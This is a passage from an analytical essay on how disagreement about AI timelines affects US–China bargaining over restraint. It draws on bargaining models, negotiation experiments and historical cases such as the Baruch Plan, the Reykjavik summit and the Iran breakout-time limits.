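Open disagreement can also delay a deal that both sides expect to reach eventually. Muhamet Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* models two bargainers who are each too optimistic about their future bargaining power but learn as they negotiate. Each may hold out, hoping that events will prove it right and force the other to concede. They agree at once if learning is slow enough, but at any speed of learning, bargainers who are patient enough can delay for an arbitrarily long time.

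Suppose two states are dividing 100 units, and each expects next year's AI models to confirm its forecast, which would let it secure 75 units. If a year's delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent, each state values waiting at 67.5 units, and no division today can give both that much. If delay reduces the value by 40 percent, each values waiting at 45 units, and they can agree now. In this example, they will wait whenever delay reduces the deal's value by less than a third.

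Lasting disagreement may be less of an obstacle than disagreement that both sides expect to resolve. In a related model, Yildiz proves that bargainers who will remain optimistic for long enough reach agreement immediately. They have little to gain from waiting if neither expects the other to change its mind. But his main model has no equivalent of leaving the talks to race, so it does not show that a deal is possible when both states value racing too highly.

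Yildiz (2011) reports that optimistic bargainers facing a near deadline tend to wait until the last moment to agree. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz find that an approaching election can also cause gridlock if each party hopes the result will strengthen its position. The release of a much more capable AI model could have the same effect on talks, and developers release new models often. A government with a short timeline would expect the next model to persuade its rival, while a sceptical government would expect it to disappoint.

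### The leader and the follower disagree

In the earlier example, the leader and the follower each lost 10 units by racing and divided 100, with 90 going to the leader if decisive AI arrived within ten years and 50 otherwise. Now suppose that neither has any secrets, but the leader puts the chance of arrival at qL and the follower puts it at qF. Their reservation values are:

- Leader: 90qL + 50(1 − qL) − 10 = 40 + 40qL
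- Follower: 10qF + 50(1 − qF) − 10 = 40 − 40qF

These add up to 80 + 40(qL − qF). A deal is possible only if the total is at most 100, which means the leader's estimate can exceed the follower's by no more than 0.5.

| Leader's estimate | Follower's estimate | Least the leader will accept | Least the follower will accept | Total | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 20 |
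| 0.2 | 0.2 | 48 | 32 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 72 | 32 | 104 | No deal |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 48 | 8 | 56 | 44 |

If both states expect a short timeline, the range of possible deals stays 20 units wide but shifts in the leader's favour. If their estimates differ by 0.6, the range can disappear or more than double, depending on which state expects the shorter timeline. It disappears when that state is the leader, because the leader expects a large gain and the follower sees no reason to compensate it for giving that up. It more than doubles when that state is the follower, because the follower fears losing and will concede a lot, while the leader asks for little.

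The wide range in the last row has its own problems. If the leader suspects that the follower has private information, it may take a generous offer as evidence that decisive AI is closer than it thought, and ask for more. The deal may also fail later. Suppose the states agree on 70 units for the leader, the middle of the range. If the leader later raises its estimate to 0.8, it will value racing at 72 units and want to leave the deal. The follower could guard against this by offering more than 72 at the start. States that disagree could also bet on their forecasts by making the terms depend on what AI turns out to do.

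So far, decisive AI has only moved units from the follower to the leader. Suppose each side also expects to lose 30 units if decisive AI arrives during a race, perhaps through an accident or a war, and that an agreement would prevent this loss. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, the leader's reservation value falls from 72 to 72 − 0.8 × 30 = 48, and the follower's falls from 32 to 32 − 0.2 × 30 = 26. The two values now total 74, so a deal is possible again.

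At these estimates, a loss of 4 units each would be just enough to make a deal possible. With a loss of 20 or more, a deal is possible whatever the two sides believe about the date. A loss greater than 40 would outweigh what the leader gains from decisive AI, so the leader would accept less the sooner it expected the technology to arrive.

The width of the range depends on which side believes in the danger. If only the leader expects to lose 30, the total is 80 and the range is 20 units wide, but if only the follower expects it, the total is 98 and the range is 2 units wide. Convincing the leader widens the range more because the leader thinks decisive AI is likely, and so gives more weight to a danger that comes with it. The agreement must also reduce the danger, because a loss that would occur with or without a treaty gives neither side a reason to sign.

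Matching timelines can make agreement harder if each government believes it is the leader. Suppose both expect to get 90 units if decisive AI arrives and, as in the initial case, neither expects any further loss. If both put the chance of decisive AI at 0.2, each will accept 48 units, and they can split the 100 evenly. If both put it at 0.8, each will demand at least 72, and no deal exists. Moving both governments from a long timeline to the same short one would therefore rule out an agreement that had been possible.

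If American models are about seven months ahead, as Finke estimates, the United States is the leader in this example. The most harmful mismatch would then be Washington expecting to win decisive AI soon while Beijing did not expect it for decades. A deal would be easier if these expectations were reversed, at least until Washington changed its estimate.

### Whether informed states would choose restraint

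If danger can make a deal possible again, governments that fully understood advanced AI might all want one. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes this case for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, then argue that this would make a race extremely dangerous for three reasons.

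A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the AI project before it was finished. AI would also have to improve very quickly to overwhelm every other military, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. The few people in charge of such a system could also overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed, rational states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing regardless of what the other did. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. If one state races alone, their description implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table reverses these two numbers.

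With these payoffs, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x expects 10x from restraint and 2x + (1 − x) from racing. Restraint is better whenever x is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

But the payoffs already include the belief that a race would be disastrous. In another example, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state concerned above all with its own survival would therefore build it. If the United States put the chance of losing control at 25 percent, or the chance of China building it at 5 percent, it would hold back. Two governments could have the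 same interests and the same facts and still choose differently because they estimate these risks differently.

Katzke and Futerman consider the possibility that a rival has not "woken up" to superintelligence. They reply that the United States would then have no reason to race, because its motive is to avoid coming second. This follows from their assumption that states seek only security. A leading state that wanted superintelligence for its benefits would see an unaware rival as an opportunity. Their argument therefore works best when governments share both a belief that AI will be decisive and a fear of it. It is much weaker when only one government holds that belief and sees mainly the benefits.

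*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how different beliefs about a race to AGI change its payoffs. The paper defines AGI as AI agents at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It starts with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind. It then lowers the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and lowers the value of racing alone because the lead may not bring dominance.

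| Outcome for a state | Supporters of a race | After counting the dangers | After also doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Fear of the dangers does not by itself remove the prisoner's dilemma, because each state still does best by racing while the other holds back. A state loses its reason to race against a rival that is certain to hold back only if it also doubts that winning would bring dominance. Even then, on these numbers, any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on the additional benefits of cooperation and on ways to influence what the rival does.

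Now suppose one government believes the payoffs in the "Supporters of a race" column and the other believes those in the last column. The enthusiast will race whatever the other government does. If the sceptic knows this, it will race too, because it values a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Both governments value mutual restraint at 3, yet they end up in a race that the enthusiast values at 2 and the sceptic at 1. A treaty could still prevent this, but it would need penalties heavy enough to deter the enthusiast, which would race even if it were sure the sceptic would comply.

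Threats of sabotage do not remove the need for shared beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that gets too close. They point out that this works only if the main states already believe that their rivals see such a project as extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that regarded AI as an ordinary industry might build a large data centre without realising that its rival was prepared to attack it.

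## Experiments on bargaining under conflicting beliefs and uncertain thresholds

When real talks fail, outsiders rarely know what each government privately expected. Experimenters can give two negotiators the same evidence, learn what each expects by rewarding honest forecasts, and see whether they reach a deal. The main experiments of this kind involve lawsuits, small sums of cash and a simulated climate disaster, not AI, and most of the participants were students. The experiments can still test whether people behave as the bargaining models predict.

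### Two forecasts from one case file

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked 98 business students to negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit. In each pair, one student played a motorcyclist demanding $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of background and testimony, and each knew the other had. A judge had read the same material and awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the students did not know this figure. Before negotiating, each student predicted the award and could earn a reward for coming close.

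Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both students submitted sealed offers, and if the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. If not, each student paid $5,000 in legal fees before the next attempt. After six failed attempts, the driver had to pay the judge's award.

Of the 49 pairs, 39 settled. The motorcyclist's prediction exceeded the driver's by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

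The bargaining range helps to explain this pattern. A pair could save $50,000 in combined fees by settling at the first attempt instead of failing at all six. If both students cared only about the money they expected to receive or pay, a deal was possible at that point as long as their predictions differed by less than $50,000. A pair with the average gap of $41,800 therefore started with a range of deals only $8,200 wide. After the first attempt failed, settling could save only $40,000, and the range disappeared. A pair with a gap of $6,562 still had a range of deals at the fifth attempt.

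Two governments with mismatched AI timelines could likewise miss their chance at a deal, which might be possible at the start of a race but not after each had spent much of what the race would cost.

In nearly all the pairs that received no special instructions, the motorcyclist predicted a larger award than the driver did. Psychologists call this tendency to read evidence in one's own favour self-serving bias. The gap alone does not prove that conflicting predictions caused the failures to agree, because stubborn people might both predict favourable awards and refuse to compromise.

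### Learning one's role after reading the file

The same three researchers and Colin Camerer had already addressed this problem in 1995 by changing when participants learned their roles. As Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case file. Others learned it only just before negotiating, after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what settlement would be fair.

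Participants who knew their role before reading the case file more often failed to settle than those who learned it afterward. Autor points out that this difference in timing no longer seemed to matter after allowing for differences in how the two sides saw the case. This suggests that the additional failures came from reading the file as an interested party, not simply from having a side to argue for.

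Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original experiment. A Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that it makes no difference when participants learn their role. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful. They found that participants who knew their role in advance gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped them, and that this fully explained why they settled less often. This mechanism therefore has more support than the size of the original effect.

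A government always knows which country it represents before it studies evidence about AI. If the bias affects officials as it affected these participants, officials in Washington and Beijing could read the same test results and sincerely reach different forecasts, each convenient for their own side. It is harder to say which forecast is convenient for AI than for a lawsuit. A motorcyclist suing for damages always wants a large award, but a government that is behind might prefer to believe that decisive AI is distant, or might use a nearby date to justify more spending.

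The stakes in the 1995 experiment were tiny. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants, so the legal fees for failing to settle came to $2.50 each. In the 1997 experiment, the students negotiated for points towards their grades in a negotiation course. People might examine their own forecasts more carefully if a mistake could endanger a country's security. But the students answered to nobody, whereas an official who revises a forecast may have to explain the change to a legislature that has already funded a policy based on the old one.

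### Experienced negotiators and longer files

Some evidence suggests that experience does not remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards negotiating real contracts in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other school districts it considered comparable to its own. Self-serving answers were correlated with failed negotiations. Autor cautions that the negotiators may have answered strategically, that some third factor may explain the pattern, and that the study was not an experiment.

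According to Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students from 12 American law schools, earlier research had found that lawyers and law students are also overconfident on average when they represent one side. This evidence is closer to diplomacy than a classroom exercise is, since lawyers and diplomats both argue for a client. But it concerns disputes in which a court or a new contract eventually shows who was right, whereas governments have no comparable record of past forecasts of decisive AI to learn from.

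Giving both sides more information may not help them agree. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had participants bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Participants' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the larger this bias was, the longer the strikes lasted. In a second experiment, more background information made the bias worse. More information gives each side more facts to choose from when supporting its own view. If the same happens with AI, two governments could share extensive test results and find more to disagree about, although these experiments measured opinions about fairness, not forecasts.

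### Asking negotiators to find their own weaknesses

Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy in their 1997 experiment. They told 23 of the 49 pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student to list some before negotiating. The other 26 pairs negotiated without this step.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
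| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only one of the pairs that made lists failed to settle. The students in this group still disagreed about the award, but the driver was as likely as the motorcyclist to predict the higher figure. The size of the gap also no longer predicted how long a pair took to settle.

Listing weaknesses worked better than a simple warning. In earlier work, the researchers had told disputants about the bias, but this changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were not.

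Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have taken the request as a hint to compromise. A government could adopt the same exercise by asking its analysts to argue against its official AI timeline. It might do so privately, since a rival could use a published list of weaknesses against it in the talks.

The exercise would be less useful to governments with different priors, because each could list the weaknesses of its own forecasting method and still trust it more than the other's.

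### Secrets when someone enforces the deal

Both sides of the lawsuit had the same information about the case. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer studied private information in a series of experiments that McAdams (1998) describes in a review of experimental research on law and economics. They put two students in a room and tossed a coin to choose a "controller", who could pick a number from a chart that set both students' payments. In one version, picking 6 paid student A $11 and student B nothing, while picking 1 paid A $4 and B $10.

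If A was the controller and acted alone, A would pick 6. But number 1 paid the pair $14 in total, so B could offer A $8 to pick it, leaving A with $12 and B with $2. The students could write such a bargain on a form, and the experimenters would pay them accordingly. When both students could see both sets of payments, 23 of 24 pairs chose the number with the highest total. When each student saw only their own payments but could talk about them, 19 of 20 pairs did so.

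Groups of three chose the number with the highest total payment least often when two students shared control and each student knew only their own payments. Only 9 of 15 groups chose it, compared with 27 of 29 with full information and 19 of 21 with private information and one controller. In the version with shared control and private information, the lower of the two controllers' numbers set everyone's payments, so either controller could prevent the deal.

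Private information therefore did little harm on its own in these simple negotiations, which is some evidence that it is not enough to explain why talks fail. However, the students had advantages that governments lack. The experimenters guaranteed every written bargain, so no student had to worry that the other would break it. States facing a commitment problem have no such guarantor. The students also did not have to reveal military or commercial secrets to strike a good bargain.

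Whether the students could pay each other also mattered. McAdams reports that Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee used a very similar design but prohibited such payments. None of the 12 decisions in that version produced the highest total. When they allowed payments and kept a single controller, 15 of 17 decisions did.

Talking face to face may have helped as well. In his review, McAdams cites research showing that bargainers who meet in person reach efficient deals more often than anonymous ones. Many experiments with anonymous bargainers have produced costly disagreements even after the experimenters removed the most obvious sources of private information.

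### A danger that starts at an uncertain point

Governments considering limits on AI may agree that there is a danger but not know how much restraint would avoid it. Economists have studied this problem with games about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, recruited 500 students at a German university and divided them into groups of ten.

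Each player received €11 to buy chips for a common pool, plus €20 that they could not spend on chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each player €0.05, regardless of who had bought it. But if the number of chips in the pool fell below a threshold, every player lost €15.

Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Everyone in these groups finished with €32.50 if each player bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. Other groups knew only a range, always centred on 150, in which every number was equally likely. A computerised wheel picked the threshold after the players had chosen. Before choosing, players told their group how much they planned to contribute, but they could break these pledges.

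| Range of possible thresholds | How the ten groups fared | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the others had none | 18% |

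Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, even though a group could still guarantee its safety cheaply. With a threshold between 140 and 160 chips, each player could buy 16 chips and finish with €32, only 50 cents less than with a known threshold.

The collapse occurs because one more chip can be worth less to its buyer than it costs. Suppose the pool already holds enough chips to be within the range. If the range is 20 chips wide, another chip reduces the chance of the €15 loss by 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75. The buyer also gets €0.05 from the pool, for a total of €0.80, but the chip costs €1. If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip is worth €1.55. The buyer breaks even at a width of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. When the range is narrower than this, players who expect the others to contribute enough have reason to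 do the same. When it is wider, each player does better by not buying the expensive chips, even though all ten would gain if everyone bought them.

Two players who both expected a threshold of about 150 would therefore make opposite choices if one thought the range was 10 chips wide and the other thought it was 20. Similarly, the two governments in the earlier example both name 2040 for decisive AI, but one is much more certain of the date. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this kind of disagreement. They gave everyone in a group the same range, and their players failed to cooperate despite having identical beliefs about the danger. Governments that share a timeline may also fail to cooperate if that timeline is very uncertain.

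Better evidence would help only if it reduced the uncertainty far enough. Narrowing the range from 30 chips to 20 did not help a single group avoid the loss. A larger potential loss could also help. If the players stood to lose €20 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to about 21 chips, and those with a range of 140 to 160 would have reason to cooperate. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter less. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that it did not affect cooperation, whereas uncertainty about the threshold did.

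The players could make promises but had no way to enforce them. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, countries need to penalize those that do not contribute. They point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. An AI treaty with effective penalties could therefore succeed where the players' pledges failed.

The game also leaves out much of what makes AI contentious. Its players all lost the same amount if they missed the threshold, which resembles an accident with an uncontrollable AI system. But a government that expects to obtain decisive AI expects to gain from crossing the threshold. The players also knew the odds on the wheel, whereas governments must judge for themselves where the danger begins, and some officials doubt that AI has any such threshold.

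Doubt about whether a threshold exists could matter more than uncertainty about where it lies. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several experimental games and reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. A government that regards AI as an ordinary technology may therefore offer less restraint than one that expects a dangerous threshold but has little idea where it is.

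## Past negotiations over weapons whose arrival date was disputed

Governments have negotiated under doubts about when a new weapon would arrive, similar to those in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment but with far more at stake than the €15 each player risked. In three cases, there is enough evidence to compare what officials expected with what they offered: the Soviet atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, American missile defence at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, and Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 agreement.

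### The Soviet bomb and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, atomic bombs were known to work, but American officials disagreed about how long the United States would be the only country to have them. People now disagree in a similar way about how long a lead in decisive AI would last.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, thought it would take the Soviet Union much longer. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes three forecasts Groves made in the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that it might take ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years, depending on effort.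 In November he told the Senate 15 to 20 years, and probably 20, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

Many scientists sided with Bush and Conant. The Franck Report, which Manhattan Project scientists completed two months before Hiroshima, estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years.

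| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1948 |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its forecast that the Soviets would have one in mid-1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005).

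Groves had private information that most of the physicists lacked. A trust he directed controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Industrialists who testified about the American plants also encouraged him. War on the Rocks reports that one thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium separation plant, including five to develop the barrier it depended on. Many physicists, by contrast, had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos.

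Groves was right that uranium and industry would be the main Soviet difficulties, but according to Gordin, he failed to allow for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb ahead of civilian needs. Groves's secret information made his forecast worse because he combined it with poor judgement about what a dictator could do.

The CIA made a similar mistake with better evidence. In January 1947 it learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts believed prewar geological surveys suggesting that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for this. Steury points out that the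 Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

Moscow could not easily have corrected these estimates. In November 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet test, foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". When the test succeeded, the Soviet government said nothing. Gordin explains that both choices were meant to prevent an American attack. A claim to have the bomb might deter one, while news of a first test might provoke one before the Soviets had built a stockpile.

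American proposals for international control took shape while officials generally assumed that a Soviet bomb was many years away. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted largely by experts including J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a United Nations authority that would control all the raw material for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in phases. The authority would spread its facilities across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

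President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch toughened it. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States gave nothing comparable in return. The plan also removed the Security Council veto over punishing violators. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as part of a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then lose little by abandoning the process.

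American concessions looked larger to officials who expected the monopoly to last longer. If the phases had taken six years, ending in 1952, an official who accepted Groves's longest forecast would have thought the United States was giving up 13 more years of monopoly, while one who accepted Bush and Conant's would have expected the monopoly to be over by then.

But the same estimates could support a deal. Robert Patterson, soon to be Secretary of War, relied on experts who estimated that the Soviets would need between 4 and 20 years to build a bomb. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, written in September 1945, he emphasised that the American monopoly would end within 20 years at most, and concluded that Washington should try to prevent an arms race while it was ahead. Patterson was thinking about the "long-range future", whereas Zaidi and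 Dafoe find that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead. An official's view of a deal could therefore depend as much on how far ahead he looked as on the forecast.

Bush's own proposal is further evidence that expecting a Soviet bomb soon did not guarantee generous terms. In November 1945 he suggested first sharing scientific information, then introducing inspections, and only at the end converting American bombs to peaceful uses. The United States might well have insisted on disarming last even if everyone in Washington had expected a Soviet bomb by 1948.

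Soviet expectations may have mattered too. Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might preserve the American monopoly, even briefly. If so, both sides were optimistic about when the monopoly would end. Suppose each year of monopoly was a gain of 5 units for the United States and a loss of 5 for the Soviet Union. If the United States expected the monopoly to last 15 more years and the Soviet Union expected four, the United States would value keeping it at 75 units and the Soviet Union would value ending it at only 20. A deal would then be possible only if the two together expected to save at least 55 units by avoiding an arms race.

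A simpler explanation, though, is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, before Washington had proposed anything. Cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection, but he may have done so mainly to answer American criticism. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

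The two governments also disagreed about who should move first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Washington wanted controls in place before it reduced its stockpile, while Moscow wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that each of several obstacles could have caused it on its own.

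The Soviet test settled the argument about the date, but no agreement followed. The United States instead developed the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. This suggests that matching beliefs were not enough to produce an agreement. It does not prove that the estimates never mattered, because relations had also become much worse since 1946.

### Missile defence at Reykjavik

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. The technology was still unproven when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986. The two came close to agreeing to eliminate all their countries' nuclear weapons within ten years.

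The Reykjavik talks between Reagan and Gorbachev broke down over how much testing of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to allow over the next ten years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 already restricted missile defences. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan offered to pledge not to withdraw from that treaty for ten years, with both sides free to continue the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev accepted the ten years but wanted work on space-based defences confined to laboratories, which Reagan thought would end the programme.

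Both leaders were therefore prepared to postpone deployment for the same period. Reagan pointed out, according to another record from the National Security Archive, that his offer came to ten and a half years, because withdrawing from the treaty required six months' notice. They disagreed about what testing during those years might lead to. If Reagan was right about SDI, a ten-year ban on tests in space would leave the United States with nothing ready to deploy in the eleventh year. But allowing those tests, if Gorbachev was right to fear SDI, would let Washington deploy a system just as the Soviet Union finished giving up its missiles.

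Secrecy explains little of this disagreement, because experts on the same side also disagreed. Reagan's speech had set off a public debate among Americans about whether such a system could work. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, attributes the failure to a lack of understanding of how technology develops. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he describes people with very different worldviews who could not communicate about it.

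Soviet scientists had reasons to doubt that SDI would be decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* reported on a December 1985 press conference where the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev appeared with other officials. Possible countermeasures included mines in orbit, coatings to protect missiles from lasers, and more missiles. A committee of Soviet scientists that included both men had concluded that countermeasures would cost a small fraction of the price of the defence.

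If Gorbachev fully accepted that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply, it is hard to explain why he sacrificed the whole deal over the laboratory limit. Reagan's refusal to accept that limit is equally hard to explain if he thought SDI had no chance of working. Each may have considered SDI's success unlikely but too important to ignore. The Soviet government hedged by starting several projects in the mid-1980s to design missiles that could overcome a system like SDI (Podvig, 2013).

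Gorbachev also had objections that would have remained even if he and Reagan had agreed on the odds that SDI would succeed. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had warned Reagan that weapons in space could serve "both for defensive and offensive aims". A laser too weak to stop a thousand missiles, for example, might still destroy satellites. Gorbachev later wrote that he could not accept eliminating weapons on Earth while opening an arms race in space. Reagan offered to share the finished defence, but Gorbachev did not believe that he would, so the dispute was partly a commitment problem.

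Later events suggest that the disagreement about SDI mattered less than it seemed to at Reykjavik. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and he and Reagan signed that treaty in December. It eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1991 the two countries signed START, which cut their long-range weapons, although they still had not agreed on SDI. The Soviet Union instead declared that it might leave START if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

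The sceptical scientists may have helped persuade Gorbachev to separate the issues, but he also wanted to reduce military spending and remove from Europe the American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union quickly. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses official Soviet documents to argue that SDI was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control. This evidence is valuable because most writing on SDI has relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out.

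Separating the issues worked because the two governments could eliminate one kind of missile without deciding whether SDI would ever stop another kind. Governments could do the same with AI by agreeing, for example, to keep it out of nuclear launch decisions. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would be harder to separate from the dispute because it would restrict the technology whose importance the governments disagreed about.

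### Iran and the one-year breakout time

The dispute over Iran concerned how quickly it could make a bomb if it decided to. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations in September 2012 that by the following summer Iran could be months or even weeks away from having enough enriched uranium for its first bomb. In April 2014 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, said it would need about two months. In June 2014 Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote that Iran did not want a bomb and would need several years to make one.

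Much of this difference came from definitions. Netanyahu and Kerry counted only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a weapon, while Zarif also counted the time needed to turn it into metal, shape it and build a working bomb. Gordin found the same problem in forecasts from the 1940s, when "five years" could mean the time to a working reactor, a first test or a large stockpile. He says forecasts about Iran still have this problem.

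In July 2015 Iran and six world powers reached an agreement that did not require them to settle the whole dispute. American negotiators had sought limits that would keep Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at a year or more. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years.

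A rough calculation shows why, under these limits, Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and a first-generation centrifuge performs about 0.8 a year. The 5,060 permitted centrifuges could therefore perform about 4,050 units a year (5,060 × 0.8) and would need about 15 months. Starting with the permitted stock, which Iran had already partly enriched, would save up to three months.

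Netanyahu told the US Congress in March 2015 that Israel's estimate of Iran's breakout time under the proposed deal was shorter than the American estimate of about a year. An expert who thought each centrifuge performed 1 separative work unit a year instead of 0.8 would get about ten months instead of twelve. The Israeli and American estimates were much closer than those of Groves and the physicists. They also didn't address whether Iran intended to build a bomb, which was the most contentious question. US intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003, while Israeli leaders continued to insist that Iran wanted a bomb.

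The breakout-time measure probably did not bring about the Iran nuclear deal by itself. American and European sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports, which gave its government a strong reason to compromise. The United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Without these changes, the negotiators could have agreed on how to calculate breakout time and still failed to reach a deal.

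The breakout-time measure also failed to satisfy the deal's critics. President Obama acknowledged that breakout time would shrink to almost nothing after about 13 years, as the limits expired, and Netanyahu made this central to his opposition. They disagreed about whether a temporary limit was better than no deal, which depended partly on what they thought Iran would do later. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

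### Evidence that AI may not provide

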